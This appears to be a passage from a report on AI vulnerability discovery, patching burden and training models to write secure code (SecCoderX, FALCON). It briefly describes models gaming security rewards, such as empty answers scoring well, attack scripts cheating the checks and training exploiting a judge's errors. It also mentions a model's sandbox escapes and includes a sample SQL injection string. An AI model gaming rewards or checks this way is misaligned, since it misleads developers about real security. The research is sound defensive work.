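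CyberGym's flaws are public, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of them. Discoveries in current software don't have this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take control of the computer. The run also wrote a patch for each flaw and cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 per flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that an unreleased Anthropic model found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reported the company's claim that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws than its predecessors.

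These are the companies' accounts of their own models. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its open-source findings, which allows a closer look. The figures below are from November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
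| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, including real flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix, for instance because users can't normally reach the affected code. That share may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic puts the most serious findings first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* had raised this concern about the first Mythos model, noting that similar models report convincing flaws in code that developers have already repaired. It adds that models do best on code like the code they trained on, such as popular open-source projects. They may therefore help less with a small company's private software.

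In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), a maintainer outside Anthropic, strongly endorses the company's free scanning service. Two weeks after pancake signed up radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, 372 reports arrived with crash logs and instructions for reproducing each flaw. pancake tested them all and found no false positives, although OpenAI's tools had already helped clear out the project's bugs earlier in the year.

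Recognising a flaw that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, collected nine flaws that Mythos had found, all probably too recent for any of the tested models to have seen in training. Several other models could explain each flaw when told where to look. The blog's benchmark tests whether models can find the same flaws without that help. Anyone who claims that a cheap model matches Mythos should specify which of the two tests it passed.

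### Who repairs the flaws

AI is also starting to appear in repairs. *Agents on the Patch Path* collected 35,774 GitHub-reviewed security advisories and searched the affected projects' histories for signs of coding agents. It then looked for the same signs in the commits that the advisories cite, which are usually the repairs. This matched 498 advisories, but 29 were false matches caused by two people who share the name of the coding agent Devin. Of the remaining 469, 448 cited a commit that directly credited an AI tool, most often Claude. For the other 21, the only sign was a cited commit that added settings or instructions for an agent.

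The 469 include 4.1% of the advisories published in 2026 up to September 23 and 1.0% of those published in 2025. From July to September, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. The true share is probably higher, since many advisories cite no commit and many developers leave out the credit. About half of the flaws were of high or critical severity, a similar proportion to that in other advisories.

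The study doesn't show whether the repairs were good. A cited commit may contain only a test, or a copy of the repair for an older version. The study measures how long GitHub took to review each advisory, not how quickly people fixed the flaws. Reviews took an average of 22 days for advisories with signs of AI and 19 days for others from the same months, which is no clear difference.

eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports 97 patched flaws as of May 22, and the number had grown more than sixfold by November. Only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had a known patch by then, though many reports were recent and maintainers don't always tell Anthropic about a fix. Large vendors have moved faster. According to Anthropic, one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

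### The cost of reports, good and bad

Someone has to read every report, including the wrong ones. Anthropic says that open-source maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports. But OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that maintainers had to sift through thousands of reports, many of them low-quality false positives. Both accounts can be true, because anyone can send a report and most people don't have Anthropic's tools for checking one.

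Better reports of security flaws make software safer, but they can also give a volunteer maintainer more work. Suppose a maintainer gets 20 reports a week and needs half an hour to check each one and three hours to fix each real flaw. If only one report is real, the maintainer spends ten hours checking and three hours fixing, and nearly three quarters of that time is wasted on false reports. If 19 are real, checking still takes ten hours, but fixing takes 57.

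The developer pancake is in roughly that position, maintaining radare2's million lines of code alone as a hobby, with a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours. Fixing 372 flaws at one hour each would take more than nine full working weeks. Research cited by OpenAI found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the year's new code.

OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings and merge duplicates before maintainers see them, and to help with the patches. Anthropic has outside firms check some findings first, but 3,225 of the 5,087 it has reported went to maintainers without that check. Projects can also sign up to receive unreviewed reports as soon as a scan finishes. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends this only for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, and concedes that many don't, so the small projects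 that most need repairs are the least able to use the service.

### Training with a vulnerability detector

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write secure code in the first place, but this requires a score for security, which is difficult to produce.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, used a second model as the judge. They trained it on known vulnerabilities and told it which type of flaw to look for in each task. Their system, SecCoderX, also compares each answer with the one the original model would have given, because a model could otherwise earn full marks for security by writing nothing. The total is

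score = F + S + L + S × L × (1 + A)

F is 1 for correct formatting. S is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 if it does. L is 1 if the answer is about as long as the original, and falls to −2 if the length changes a lot. A measures how similar the structure is, from 0 to 1. A repaired `find_orders` with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. Repeating the vulnerable version scores 2, and an empty answer scores −3.

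For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, this training raised the average share of secure answers on two benchmarks from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the score for working code fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score that counts security only to the extent that the code works rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. The paper's claimed gain of about 10% is relative, and the absolute gain is about three percentage points. Still, two earlier methods cut the same score to around 20% because they made the code safer by making it work less often.

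The researchers conclude that models already have the knowledge they need to write secure code and that a suitable reward gets them to use it. The self-review results support this conclusion, though training on thousands of scored answers could also have taught the models something new.

### Feedback from real attacks

A judge that reads code makes mistakes, and a model under training can learn to exploit them. Le and colleagues built a system called FALCON that attacks the program instead. With `find_orders`, it might work like this:

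1. An attacking model writes a script that calls the function with `x' OR 'a'='a`. It doesn't have to say what the right result would be.
2. A check rejects scripts that cheat, for example by replacing the function with a vulnerable one of their own.
3. The script runs in a closed environment, which records what happens.
4. Fixed rules look for a crash or for signs of one of a few dozen weaknesses. In the version for repairing code, a language model judges any record that the rules can't decide.
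5. If the attack worked, the coding model receives the script, the record and the reason, and tries again.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds of feedback from FALCON and from three alternatives. They then scored the code with tests that none of the four had access to, counting only answers that were both secure and correct.

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own measure | Gain in the hidden tests |
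|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| AI judge reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
| AI-written tests with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the share of secure and correct answers rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. But none of the steady progress that the AI judge reported was real, so a developer who relied on that judge would have wrongly believed that the code was getting safer.

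The same thing can happen in training. When Le and colleagues used FALCON as a reward for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the trained model scored 68.7% on the hidden tests, compared with 57.1% using a reward from static analysis and 54.5% using one from a learned judge. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the static analysis and judge rewards both kept rising while the hidden test results got worse. Combining FALCON with the learned judge gave the 7B model its highest score, 77.3%.

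FALCON finds only the flaws that its attacks trigger, people had to write its rules by hand, and running the attacks takes time. It also helped much less in whole projects. On SusVibes, it raised the share of patches that passed the security tests by only three to five percentage points, to 25% for GPT-5.4.

### Better scores can hide a worse corpus

On this evidence, newer models don't reason worse about security. They are far better at finding flaws than the models of early 2025, and about as good or slightly better at writing secure code. These results don't fit a strong form of the decline hypothesis, in which each new model is worse than the last.

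The corpus may still be making models more likely to write insecure code, with larger model sizes, better tools and security training more than offsetting the effect. SecCoderX made models write safer code without changing their original training data, so a company could do the same and never notice that its data had deteriorated. Scores for finding flaws are an especially poor guide to this effect, because an agent that can run attacks may succeed even if its first guesses get worse.

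A fair comparison has to change the corpus and the later training separately. The security pass rates in this example are invented:

| | Older corpus | Newer corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Without security training | 60% | 54% |
| With security training | 75% | 74% |

If a company's previous model is in the top left cell and its new one is in the bottom right, the company sees a gain of 14 points. Only the other two cells show that the newer corpus lowered the score by six points and that security training recovered most of that loss.

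To fill in such a table, researchers would train models of the same size on equal amounts of code from an older and a newer crawl, with the same filters. Because people's code also changes over the years, this comparison would not show whether AI was responsible for any difference. To test that, researchers could replace a known share of the functions in the older crawl with versions that current models write for the same purpose, and train another model on the result. Comparing this model with the one trained on the original older crawl would isolate the effect of AI authorship, which adding or removing flaws in a corpus would not do.

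Researchers should test all three abilities, but the damage ought to appear first in the code the raw model writes. They can look for small changes by cutting off `find_orders` just before the query and comparing the probabilities that each model gives to safe and unsafe continuations. An increase in unsafe code from 10% to 12% would be hard to detect in a few hundred finished programs, but researchers can read these probabilities directly from the model and average them over many functions.
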